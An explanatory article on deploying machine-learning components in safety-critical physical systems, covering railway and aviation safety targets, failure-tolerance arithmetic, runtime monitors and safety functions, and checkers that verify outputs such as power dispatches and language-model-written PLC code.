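# Using AI in safety-critical physical systems: failure tolerance, verifiability and assurance

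## Safety-critical systems and learned components

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, ventilators, radiation therapy machines, power grid controls and the brakes of cars and trains. Engineers have made many of these systems very dependable. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites airline industry figures for 2022, according to which a person who took one jet flight every day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

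Manufacturers and researchers are now putting machine learning into safety-critical systems, mostly for tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as recognising a pedestrian, reading an X-ray or finding the track ahead of a train. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. It will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can list those cases in advance. The difficulty is deciding where such a component is acceptable and what safeguards it needs.

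"Safety" has a narrow sense in this field. The committee limited it to physical harm and excluded the privacy, fairness and economic questions that public debate often includes in "AI safety".

### The basic terms, on a train brake

The automatic air brake, which goes back to a patent of 1869, engages when air pressure drops. A compressor on the locomotive fills a pipe that runs the length of the train, and the pressure in this pipe keeps the brakes off. Each car has its own tank of compressed air. When the pressure in the pipe drops, a control valve on each car lets the stored air into a cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose or a parted coupling also lets air out, so the train stops even if the driver does nothing.

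Engineers across industries define a hazard as a "potential source of harm" (Electropedia, *hazard*, 2013), such as a train that cannot stop in time or a parked train that can roll away. The risk from a hazard depends on how often the harm occurs and how severe it is, and tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given setting. The National Academies committee considers a system safe when its risk is below that level. A safe system therefore still carries some risk, and a military aircraft may be considered safe at a level of risk that would ground the same aircraft in airline service.

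A safe state is a condition that the system can enter and stay in without causing harm. For a train this is standing still, but the need to stay in that state is easy to overlook. On the evening of 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, with one locomotive running to keep up the air supply. The engineer set seven hand brakes but tested them with the locomotive's air brakes still on, so the test did not show whether the hand brakes could hold the train alone. Then the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, and the air began to leak. Pressure in the pipe fell by about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to trigger the control valves. Shortly before one in the morning the train rolled off towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and 47 people died. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's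 *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, at least 17 and possibly 26 hand brakes were needed to hold the train.

A specification states precisely what a component must and must not do. The US railway safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020), has published rules for train brakes that come close to a specification. The main brake must be able to stop the train from its top speed within the distance between signals. If the train line breaks, the train must stop. Emergency braking must be available at all times. No train may move if fewer than 85 percent of its cars have working brakes, and railways may not depend on the air brake to hold unattended equipment. An inspector can check each of these rules on a real train.

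Verification means showing that a component, or an answer, meets its specification. An engineer can put a brake control valve on a bench, lower the pressure at the stated rate and watch whether the valve opens. Validation means showing that the specification is right for the real task. The Lac-Mégantic accident shows why the two should be kept apart. The Board attributed the failure of the automatic brakes to the slowness of the leak, not to broken valves. Every valve on that train could well have passed its bench test, because the valves were not meant to hold an unattended train against a slow leak. The hand brakes were meant to do that, and the railway's rules told crews not to rely on air brakes. American rules now also require a railway to send a qualified employee to check that unattended equipment is secure when it knows that outside emergency responders have been on or around it.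 At Nantes the railway sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives.

### How conventional safety engineering proceeds

Engineers had an established way of building safety-critical systems long before machine learning arrived. The SRI report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it in general terms, and industry standards provide the details: IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general, ISO 26262 for cars, and DO-178C for aviation software.

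Designers begin by searching for hazards, under stated assumptions about the environment in which the system will operate. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this is not an exact science and that even the best methods need skill and experience. For each hazard, the designers try to remove the cause, for example by removing fuel and ignition sources where the hazard is fire. Where they cannot, they add something that limits the damage, such as a fire suppression system. This creates a new hazard, since the suppression system can itself fail, so they repeat the search several times.

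Designers separate the parts of a system that deal with hazards from the rest, and protect those parts from faults elsewhere. On a train, the brake valve has to work whatever happens to the heating or the passenger displays. Separation is meant to save time and money as much as to protect the critical parts. The strictest methods are slow and expensive, and complexity leads to faults, so the part of the system that needs those methods should be small and simple. Some mundane functions still count as critical. Event logging may be one, because investigators will need the log after an accident.

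This leads to the requirements, which describe what the system must bring about in the world, such as the train stopping before the next signal. The designers must also write down their assumptions about the world, such as how slippery the rails get and how steep the line is. Bloomfield and Rushby regard these assumptions as often the most difficult and error-prone part of the process. Specifications then define how the system and each of its parts must behave to meet the requirements, and the builders implement those specifications.

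The builders must then show that the specifications together fulfil the requirements, and that the finished hardware and software fulfil the specifications. They must also show that anything in the product that no requirement called for can do no unacceptable harm, such as the unused parts of a software library installed only for its trigonometric functions. Bloomfield and Rushby call these three tasks intent, correctness and innocuity. They hold that people can, in principle, carry out all three with perfect accuracy, which nobody can claim for validation. Engineers combine the results in an assurance case, a structured argument with supporting evidence.

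The method depends on near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with each, a requirement that Bloomfield and Rushby put at its centre. A bench test of a brake valve, for example, persuades an engineer because they also know why the valve opens.

### What a learned component changes

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) and an earlier railway paper describe safe.trAIn, a research project that aims to produce a safety argument for a driverless regional train on open track. According to *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, the train's track detector uses a neural network that returns a mask marking each pixel of a camera image as track or not track.

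Developers train the network on pictures for which the right mask is already known, rather than writing rules for it. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a "loss function" that measures how far the network's masks are from the right ones. Large networks have millions or billions of weights. The developers stop when the loss is low enough, and they hope that a network that does well on these pictures will also do well on similar ones.

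Unlike the brake rules, a rule for the detector would have to define, in terms of pixel brightness, what a rail looks like at dusk, under snow, half hidden by weeds or across a level crossing. Nobody can write such a rule, so training examples take its place. The National Academies committee states that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples.

A specification made of labelled examples can itself be wrong. If someone labels a footpath as track, a network that reproduces the mistake still meets the specification. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* identifies wrong labels as one of the especially critical concerns for the track detector, along with synthetic images that differ from real ones and a lack of robustness. Examples can also teach something that nobody intended. If masts stand beside the line in every training image, the network may come to depend on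 the masts, and nothing in the specification rules that out.

A rule about "any break in the train line" also covers breaks that have not happened yet, whereas a collection of pictures covers only those pictures and others close to them, and it is hard to define how close they must be. According to the National Academies committee, this is because a camera picture consists of so many separate values that any two pictures are far apart, and because developers often train on data gathered for a different purpose. Existing methods also have trouble telling whether a new picture is close enough to be covered, which an operator would want to know when the train enters unfamiliar conditions.

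The component's behaviour is also statistical. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee a correct result on the next one. Mathematical bounds on the error exist, but the committee points out that they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. Brake shoe wear is statistical too, but engineers know how it happens and can measure it.

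Inspecting a learned component does not help either. Engineers can take a valve apart or read a program's code, but the weights of a large network are not divided into parts with distinct purposes. Inspection will not reveal a gap in the training data. It also cannot establish innocuity, meaning that any parts no requirement called for are harmless, because nobody can identify which weights those are. The errors can also be odd. In one experiment, researchers changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that a person sees no difference, and AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 made deep learning popular, classified the result as an ostrich.

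Railways have always relied on the driver's eyes, which nobody could specify or take apart, and no written rule for detecting obstacles existed before a network took over the task. But the driver was outside the part of the system that engineers had to assure, whereas the learned component that replaces the driver is inside it. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), the earlier paper on the same train, found no safety standard at the time that described how to develop or assure a safety-critical system of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand such components almost completely and would put as little trust in them as possible. They acknowledge another school, which tries to collect evidence about the component itself, and expect that practice will need some of both approaches.

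### Ninety-seven percent and one in a billion

The National Academies committee wrote that the best computer vision algorithm correctly classifies 97.0 percent of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. By comparison, a common baseline for a safety-critical system that contains an algorithm is an error rate of one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The committee concluded that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

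The two figures measure different things, however. The 97.0 percent is measured over pictures and counts every error, whether or not it could harm anyone. The one in a billion describes the failure of a whole system. The committee's summary gives no unit, but in commercial aviation, as Bloomfield and Rushby derive it, the figure means at most one catastrophic failure in about a billion hours of operation. Converting one figure into the other requires assumptions. Suppose a camera on a train delivers ten pictures a second and the network gets three in a hundred wrong, or 1,080 an hour. If the next picture usually corrects the mistake, and the train acts only on what many pictures agree on, most of these errors will have no effect. But if the errors come in runs, for example because low sun blinds the camera for half a minute, the same 97 percent accuracy could be disastrous.

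The 97.0 percent is also a generous measure of the algorithm's accuracy. It comes from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), whose largest model had the right label among its five best guesses for 97.0 percent of the pictures. Its first guess was right for 84.3 percent, and a train has to act on a single answer. ImageNet's creators allowed five guesses because many photographs show several objects. But *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that when newer models got the right label only on a later guess, they had confused one object in the picture with another only about a fifth of the time. The other cases look more like plain mistakes.

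The study describes knowledge as of the end of 2024, and its best algorithm was already five years old by then. Later papers report better results with a single guess. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0 percent for a model trained on ImageNet alone, and *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) reports more than 90 percent for EVA-02, which had extensive earlier training on other images. This is real progress, but it does little to change the comparison. Even a perfect score on this benchmark could not settle it, because the test set that Tan and Le used has 100,000 pictures, too few to reveal a rate of one in a billion. ImageNet results also don't show how well a detector would do if it only had to tell track from not-track through one fixed camera. It may do far better than any of these models, or worse in fog.

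The committee's practical conclusion still holds after these corrections because it does not depend on the exact size of the gap. Engineers have to design systems that meet the required failure rate even though the learned component does not. They can add radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) for when the camera fails, or build a component that outputs an estimate of its uncertainty, so that the train slows down when the uncertainty is high.

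Whether such measures are enough depends on how often, if at all, the proposed use can tolerate an error, and on whether a person, another sensor or a simple checking procedure can recognise the error in time. For a train, that means while there is still enough track left to stop.

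## How much error an application can tolerate

Engineers work out how much error a learned component can be allowed by starting from the harm that people accept from the whole system and working back to the component. A component that suggests which pump a mechanic should look at next can be wrong every day without hurting anyone, while one that steers an airliner close to the ground may have to work for the whole life of the fleet without a serious error.

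### From accepted harm to a target

Aviation's target of one in a billion dates back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10 percent of them. It concluded that system failures should cause less than one severe accident in ten million flight hours. Checking a design against this figure would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which the authority found impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹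 per hour). A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power.

*System Design and Analysis*, an older text from the Joint Aviation Authorities, which once coordinated Europe's aviation rules, says the number 100 was chosen "arbitrarily". The choice matters because if an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each just met its limit, system failures alone would cause one severe accident in a million hours, as many as all causes together did before. The FAA doesn't treat 10⁻⁹ as a goal for the accident rate, and it doesn't accept a calculation that meets this figure as sufficient when experience shows that the failure can happen. It has kept the figure because aircraft built under this guidance, which includes much besides the numbers, have had an acceptable record.

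A second derivation gives about the same result. US guidance requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which again gives a rate of about one in a billion hours. Hours are a natural unit because, as the International Federation of Airworthiness argues, the time people are exposed to a risk relates best to their lives. A hundred years is about 876,000 hours, so at one fatal accident per million hours, someone who spent a hundred years in the air would more likely than not be in a fatal accident.

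The FAA lets less severe failures happen more often, raising the permitted rate a hundredfold at each step down from catastrophic to hazardous, major and minor. A catastrophic failure condition would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous one may seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the crew. A major one may cause injuries or add significantly to the crew's workload, and a minor one adds slightly to that workload.

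Rates of this kind suit parts that wear out or break at a steady pace. The JAA did not apply them directly to software, because nobody can feasibly assess how many errors remain in a program after development and testing. Aviation instead regulates how strictly software developers must work, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. A learned component fits neither approach well, because it is software but also has an error rate that developers can measure on test data.

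Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL). Each level limits how often a safety function may fail and sets how strictly engineers must develop it. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, failures are counted per demand instead of per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, describes level 1 as allowing at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands and level 4 as allowing at most one in 10,000.

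| Scheme | Grade | Highest accepted rate per hour | Highest accepted rate per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, per failure condition | Minor (software level D) | about 1 in 1,000 | – |
| | Major (C) | about 1 in 100,000 | – |
| | Hazardous (B) | about 1 in 10 million | – |
| | Catastrophic (A) | about 1 in 1 billion | – |
| IEC 61508, per safety function | SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
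| | SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| | SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| | SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor gets out of control about once in ten years, and the operator and regulator accept one explosion in 5,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail on one demand in 500, which falls under level 2. This calculation is easy, but it depends on the accepted explosion rate, which the standard does not set. IEC (2010), the standards body's guide to these methods, describes several ways of deriving a level, some with numbers and some without, and makes the choice depend on the industry and the circumstances. British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and according to Ladkin (2008) the safety regulator uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a system meets that requirement.

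How much harm people accept also depends on who or what causes it. Road accidents kill about 35,000 people a year in the United States, with a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby first consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars, which would make them about ten times safer. At an average of 25 miles an hour, this is 2.5 deaths in 100 million hours (they print 4 in 10 million, which does not match their own figures). They doubt that the public would accept this, and quote Herbert Diess, then chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 from driverless cars would be a disaster. They report wide agreement that self-driving cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At the same speed, that is between 2.5 deaths in a billion hours and 2.5 in ten billion,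 which is about as strict as the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

### From the target to an error rate

These targets limit harm or dangerous failures, and most errors of a component cause neither. Four factors connect the error rate with the harm:

harm rate = decisions per hour × error probability × share of errors not caught in time × share of uncaught errors that meet a dangerous situation

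Suppose a component makes 10 decisions an hour and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Nothing catches its errors, and one error in 100 comes at a moment when it can hurt someone. The harm rate is 10 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 an hour, or one accident in 10,000 hours. If the target is one accident in ten million hours, that rate is 1,000 times too high, so something has to catch 99.9 percent of the errors.

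A component's failure tolerance is how often it may be wrong before the whole system exceeds its accepted rate of harm. For example, if a component may be wrong once in a million decisions when nothing catches its errors, it may be wrong once in 10,000 when a check catches 99 percent of them. A system that exceeds its accepted rate can therefore be fixed with a better component or a better check. Because the same network's failure tolerance depends on the system that uses it, a benchmark score cannot settle whether a use is acceptable.

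It is easy to put the wrong numbers into the multiplication, partly because it can be unclear what counts as one decision. When errors come in runs, as when low sun blinds the train camera, a whole run is closer to one long error than to many separate ones.

A more serious problem is that the factors may depend on each other. The FAA warns analysts about this when they combine the probability of a system failure with that of, say, bad weather. The National Academies committee points out that machine learning methods tend to make more mistakes in less common situations. Dangerous situations are usually uncommon, so learned components may well make more mistakes in them. Suppose the component in the example is wrong 5 percent of the time in the dangerous 1 percent of situations and only 0.05 percent of the time in the rest. Its average error rate is still about one in 1,000, so a test that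 reports only the average would show no difference. But the harm rate is now 10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005 an hour, 50 times higher than before. Developers therefore need to know the error rate in dangerous situations, for which they usually have the fewest examples.

The same caution applies to the share of errors caught. If fog blinds both the camera and the second sensor meant to catch its errors, the check fails just when the component does. If the check is a person, the share may not have an accepted value, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. It does give credit for crew actions, but only if they need no exceptional skill or strength, and it asks manufacturers to consider what information the crew has, how complex the action is and how long pilots take to respond.

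Regulators also limit how far a manufacturer may rely on dangerous situations being rare. The FAA's guidance normally assigns a probability of 1 to conditions for which the aircraft is designed, such as landing in very poor visibility, even though most landings take place in clear weather. For rarer events it lists accepted figures, such as about 3.5 cargo compartment fires in 100 million flight hours. Even with a figure that low, the FAA requires any single failure that disables the fire protection to meet the criteria for a major failure condition, no more than about one in 100,000 flight hours. Multiplying the probabilities alone would allow the protection to be out of order nearly 3 percent of the time while keeping the probability of a fire during an outage below one in a billion.

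US aviation rules also prohibit designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, whatever its probability, with a few exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or matter only in extremely rare conditions. A design in which one wrong output from a learned component could bring down an aircraft would be hard to reconcile with this rule, however rarely the component was wrong.

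### Stopping, time and the direction of the error

Errors are easiest to tolerate when the system can still reach a safe state. A fail-safe design enters such a state when something breaks, as a train does by stopping when its brake pipe bursts. A fail-operational design has to keep working after a failure because stopping would cause harm. Aviation uses "fail-safe" more broadly. The FAA's fail-safe concept requires designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic. Since an aircraft cannot stop in the air, designers often meet this requirement with spare engines and hydraulic systems, which make the aircraft fail-operational in the narrower sense above.

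The difference affects cost as well as safety. A train needs only a working brake to reach its safe state, not a second system that can drive it. An aircraft that loses its main flight control needs a second system that can fly and land it. If nothing else on board can do a learned component's job, there is no backup when that component fails.

The same error can have different consequences seconds apart, because a system can lose its safe state that quickly. Pilots can abandon a takeoff until the aircraft reaches its decision speed, after which they can no longer count on stopping on the remaining runway. The FAA's list of accepted figures gives 150 abandoned takeoffs per million flights, but only 7 per million close to that speed. A false warning early in the run causes a delay. Just before the decision speed, the same warning could lead to a dangerous stop, and a little later the crew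 would have to take off whether or not it was true.

The faster an error causes harm, the less time there is to catch it. According to the JAA's text, crew checks have no value against a catastrophic failure that comes suddenly and without warning. Even a slow check is useful when a tank is warming by a degree an hour, but a car two seconds from a collision needs an automatic one. An application can also tolerate more error if someone can undo the result. An operator can reset a cooling temperature that was too high, but nobody can reverse a dose of radiation.

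Finally, a component that detects something can miss what is there or raise a false alarm. The formula has to be worked out separately for each error, because they are dangerous in different situations. For a car's emergency brake, a miss is dangerous when there is an obstacle ahead, and a false alarm is dangerous when another car follows closely behind. Developers can often trade one kind of error for the other by changing the confidence threshold at which the component acts. Where only misses do harm, they can set the threshold very low and accept more false alarms.

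### Four uses compared

Learned components that predict when a machine part will need maintenance can have a high failure tolerance, provided that mechanics keep up their regular inspections. A missed fault then remains until the next inspection, as it would have without the prediction, and a false alarm wastes a few hours of work. The tolerance is lower if the operator inspects less often because it trusts the predictions. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a part fails unnoticed at a rate of 4 in a million hours. If mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the probability that it has failed by the time of the check is about 4 in 1,000. The limit for hidden failures where one further failure would be catastrophic is 1 in 1,000, so mechanics would have to check the part every 250 hours. An airline that went from 250 hours to 1,000 because of a learned prediction would make the prediction part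 of its safety argument, and missed faults would then affect safety.

An AI component that adjusts a large building's cooling pumps and fans to save electricity makes many decisions, but temperatures change over minutes, so an operator or an ordinary thermostat can correct a bad setting. If a conventional limit switch turns off equipment that gets too hot, an error usually wastes energy or causes an interruption. In a hospital, however, the equipment that shuts down may be keeping a patient alive.

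A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second and needs roughly 50 metres to stop on a dry road once the brakes are on, so an emergency braking system has very little time to act. As long as a human driver is paying attention, the system supplements the driver, and a miss leaves the car no worse off than a car without it. In a driverless car, a miss leads directly to a collision. False alarms are a problem in both, because the system spends nearly all its time monitoring clear roads. If it made 36,000 independent decisions an hour and raised one false alarm per million decisions, it would brake for no reason about once every 28 hours. Designers therefore cannot simply make the system more sensitive to reduce misses, because that would cause more false alarms.

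A reactor shutdown system can tolerate false alarms better than misses. An unnecessary shutdown interrupts electricity production and puts some strain on the plant, but failing to shut down in an emergency could be catastrophic. The fuel still gives off heat after shutdown, so something must keep cooling it. The shutdown itself, however, can follow simple rules, such as a limit on temperature or pressure. A learned component therefore has little to offer there, though it might well improve the ordinary control of the plant, with the shutdown system as a backup.

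### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), two researchers at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, discuss this last arrangement in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. They argue that much research tries to make a learned component safe when it would be enough to use it safely. To make the component itself safe, developers could choose only techniques for which assurance is possible, but this makes machine learning difficult. They could impose rules during training, but it is hard to be sure that the rules are complete, and cautious rules would keep the component from learning as well as it could. Or they could check every output against rules, but they would then discard any output that the rules don't recognise, even one that is better than what a conventional controller would have done.

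Winther and Fredriksen point out that safety is never the main purpose of a new system. People build cars to travel, and they mostly add learned components to improve performance. If a separate safety function built from well-understood conventional parts prevents the harm, a bad decision by the learned component triggers that function and interrupts the service. They therefore see AI in safety-critical systems as often more a reliability concern than a safety concern. Reliability problems are easier to tolerate because they usually require much less rigorous evidence.

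Winther and Fredriksen's first scenario is a plant that already has an ordinary controller and an independent safety function, as nuclear power plants do. The engineers add a learned controller and a monitor. In each control cycle, the monitor uses the state of the plant, not the learned controller's output, to decide which controller will run the next cycle. Since nobody relies on the learned controller for safety, it gets as much freedom as possible and can even keep learning in operation. According to Winther and Fredriksen, the safety argument then needs only one addition, evidence that the new parts cannot interfere with the safety function.

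This argument is persuasive, but one addition may not be enough. Safety functions also fail, and the more often they have to act, the more often a failure leads to an accident. Suppose the old controller triggers the shutdown function once in ten years and the function fails once in 1,000 demands. That allows one accident in 10,000 years. If a learned controller triggers the function once a month and its failure rate stays the same, accidents become 120 times as frequent, or one in about 83 years. With more than one demand a year, the function's failure target under IEC 61508 would also be set per hour instead of per demand.

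Winther and Fredriksen partly provide for this. They assume that the old controller triggers the safety function no more often than is acceptable, and the monitor is meant to keep the learned controller from triggering it too often. But they describe the monitor as a way to protect reliability. If the accident rate depends on how often the safety function has to act, the monitor also belongs in the safety argument, because it reduces how often that happens. Their claim holds when unnecessary interventions are harmless and when someone has set a limit on the number of interventions and checks that the system stays below it.

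### Where no separate safety function exists

In Winther and Fredriksen's second scenario, the ordinary controller is also responsible for safety, with no independent safety system behind it. Engineers who add a learned controller must show that the monitor notices in time when the system leaves its permitted range and hands control back, that the ordinary controller can then avoid an unsafe state, and that neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the ordinary controller fail. Winther and Fredriksen prefer the first scenario and acknowledge that the monitor matters far more for safety in the second, but they consider the second workable in many situations, depending mainly on how fast the system can change state. A tank that fills over an hour leaves plenty of time for the switch, but an aircraft close to the ground may not.

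Both scenarios upgrade a system that an older controller already runs well, an assumption that fits a chemical plant better than road driving. Winther and Fredriksen illustrate their argument with what they describe as a simplified example, a car in which a learned component handles cruise control and warns of vehicles in the blind spot, while conventional technology keeps the car in its lane and prevents collisions. They suggest sensors that follow a cable in the road for lane keeping, and lidar or radar with simple rules for preventing collisions. Few roads have such a cable, and radar also picks up bridges, signs and metal covers in the road, which a simple rule has trouble telling from a stopped car. The blind-spot warning can be treated as non-critical only if the collision function also covers the side of the car. Later in the paper they concede that AI may be the only realistic option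 for autonomous driving, and that "we are stuck" if developers then cannot establish enough assurance.

Bloomfield and Rushby also find that a guard for a self-driving car usually needs machine learning to perceive other vehicles. If so, the guard raises the same question of how much error the system can tolerate.

The driverless train has both kinds of use on board. A learned component chooses the speed between stations to save energy, and conventional railway signalling acts as a safeguard. The signalling goes to "stop" when it detects a fault and can limit how far the train may travel, so if the component chooses badly, the train runs late or brakes sharply. Winther and Fredriksen's claim fits this case well. But signalling keeps trains apart and does not detect a tree across the track. The driver used to do that, so the driverless train lacks the older controller that the second scenario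 needs to take over. A monitor that watches only the train's speed and position would detect nothing unusual until the train hit the tree. An error by the obstacle detector is therefore a safety problem.

In such a case the designers can still change other factors in the formula, for example by reducing the train's speed. A train that travels at 90 kilometres an hour and slows by 0.8 metres per second every second needs about 390 metres to stop. At half the speed it needs about 100. The detector then gets many more pictures of the tree before the last moment to brake, and so has more chances to correct an early miss. A train that slows down only when the detector is uncertain gains the same extra chances, but it won't slow down if the detector misses the tree and reports a clear track with full confidence.

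## Which answers can be checked: closed and open solution sets

If the driverless train's obstacle detector misses a tree, nothing on board can identify the error. For some other tasks, a simple procedure can identify a wrong answer, so even an unreliable component may be acceptable.

A problem has a closed solution set if a criterion fixes the acceptable answers in advance and a person or program can apply it to any proposed answer. For example, anyone can check whether a timetable for a single-track railway ever puts two trains on the same stretch of track at the same time, however the planner produced it. A problem has an open solution set if no complete criterion separates acceptable from unacceptable answers in advance, as when a camera has to decide whether a dark shape beside the road is a person. The distinction doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, since a timetable has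 a vast number of acceptable versions and the question about the shape has only two answers.

The terms "closed solution set" and "open solution set" are less established than the ideas behind them. In software testing, an "oracle" is a means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that some programs have no usable oracle, including programs that people write because they don't know the answer. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Blum and Kannan looked for a way to check a program's output on the input at hand, instead of proving the program correct for every input.

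### Finding an answer and checking it

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, because finding it may mean searching through a huge number of candidates, while checking means testing one. The check may also use a much simpler operation. In 1994 a user discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Anyone can catch this error without knowing how a processor divides, because multiplying the result by 3,145,727 gives a number 256 below 4,195,835. *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) proposed building such checks into hardware and software to run alongside the calculation.

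Some answers are hard to check unless the program also supplies evidence for them. Suppose an engineer wants to give each radio transmitter on a site one of two frequencies, so that transmitters that interfere with each other never share one. If a program finds an assignment, the engineer can check it by comparing the frequencies of each interfering pair. But if the program answers that no assignment exists, the engineer has nothing to check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that also output a witness, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check. When no assignment exists, the witness is a ring of an odd number of transmitters, each of which interferes with the next. Frequencies have to alternate around the ring, so the last transmitter would get the same frequency as the first, with which it interferes. The engineer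 can confirm this without knowing how the program found the ring.

A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a component's proposed answer and is simpler than the component itself. McConnell and colleagues argue that it may be possible to formally prove a checker correct even when the program it checks is too complicated for such a proof. A checker also protects against a wrong method as well as programming mistakes, and it tests the program every time the program is used. They were writing about conventional programs, but the argument is at least as strong for learned components, because nobody can inspect their weights for errors.

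"Certifying Algorithms" lists more than 100 algorithms that provide a witness, and it proves that in principle every deterministic program can be given a weak form of one. This result doesn't help with learned components, because the construction starts from a formal proof that the program is correct. In practice, someone has to find a suitable witness for each problem, and for many problems nobody has found one.

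### A power dispatch

A dispatch sets how much electricity each power station generates. Suppose a town, C, needs 300 megawatts (MW). Station A can supply them at 20 euros per megawatt-hour and station B at 50. Three identical lines connect A, B and C in a triangle, and each can carry 170 MW. Electricity spreads over all available paths, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. Some of A's power reaches the town directly and some goes through B.

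In the simplified equations that grid engineers use for quick calculations, the flow on a line is proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at its ends. A component that proposes a dispatch can therefore supply the angles as a witness for checking the proposal.

Suppose it proposes 240 MW from A and 60 MW from B, with angles of 180 at A, 120 at B and 0 at C. The checker subtracts the angles and gets 180 MW from A to C, 120 MW from B to C and 60 MW from A to B. It then tests whether these flows match the dispatch. Station A sends out 180 + 60 = 240 MW, B receives 60, generates 60 and sends out 120, and the town receives 300, so the network equations hold. Finally, the checker compares each flow with the limit and rejects the dispatch because the line from A to C would carry 10 MW too much.

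| Dispatch (A / B) | A to C | B to C | A to B | Cost per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 / 60 MW | 180 MW | 120 MW | 60 MW | €7,800 | rejected |
| 180 / 120 MW | 160 MW | 140 MW | 20 MW | €9,600 | accepted |
| 210 / 90 MW | 170 MW | 130 MW | 40 MW | €8,700 | accepted |

Both accepted dispatches respect the limits, although one wastes 900 euros an hour. The checker can also use a short argument to determine whether a dispatch is the cheapest. Each megawatt of generation moved from B to A saves 30 euros and adds a third of a megawatt to the line from A to C. That line reaches its limit when A generates 210 MW, so no acceptable dispatch costs less than 8,700 euros. McConnell and colleagues describe the general form of this argument, called linear programming duality. The checker does not need it for safety, because a dispatch that is merely too expensive is not dangerous.

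A real grid has hundreds of stations, and operators must also decide which ones to run. With 100 stations there are about 10³⁰ on-off combinations, which makes the search hard, but the check is still a calculation on one proposed dispatch. If a learned component finds good dispatches quickly, an operator can use it without knowing how it works, provided a slower conventional program is available when the checker rejects a proposal.

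### Controller code written by a language model

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs machinery such as conveyors, pumps and presses. Many times a second, it reads the sensors, runs its program once and sets its outputs, a cycle called a scan. Large language models can now write these programs from a description in ordinary language.

A language model might write a two-line program for a mixer with a guard door. The first line turns the motor on if someone presses start. The second turns it off if someone presses stop or the door is open. Engineers want the motor to be off after every scan in which the door is open. A model checker determines whether a program, or a simplified model of it, can ever violate a property like this. Here it has to check 16 situations, which are the combinations of start button, stop button, door, and whether the motor was already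 running. The property holds in all of them. If the two lines were in the opposite order, the property would fail in the four situations in which the door is open and someone presses start, and the model checker would return one of them as a counterexample.

A program that never turns the motor on would also pass, so engineers must also check that the motor starts when someone presses start, nobody presses stop and the door is closed. They also need a tool that can handle larger programs, because each yes-or-no value a program remembers doubles the number of possible situations, and 30 such values give more than a billion. Model checkers can avoid going through these situations one at a time, but they may still be unable to check large programs.

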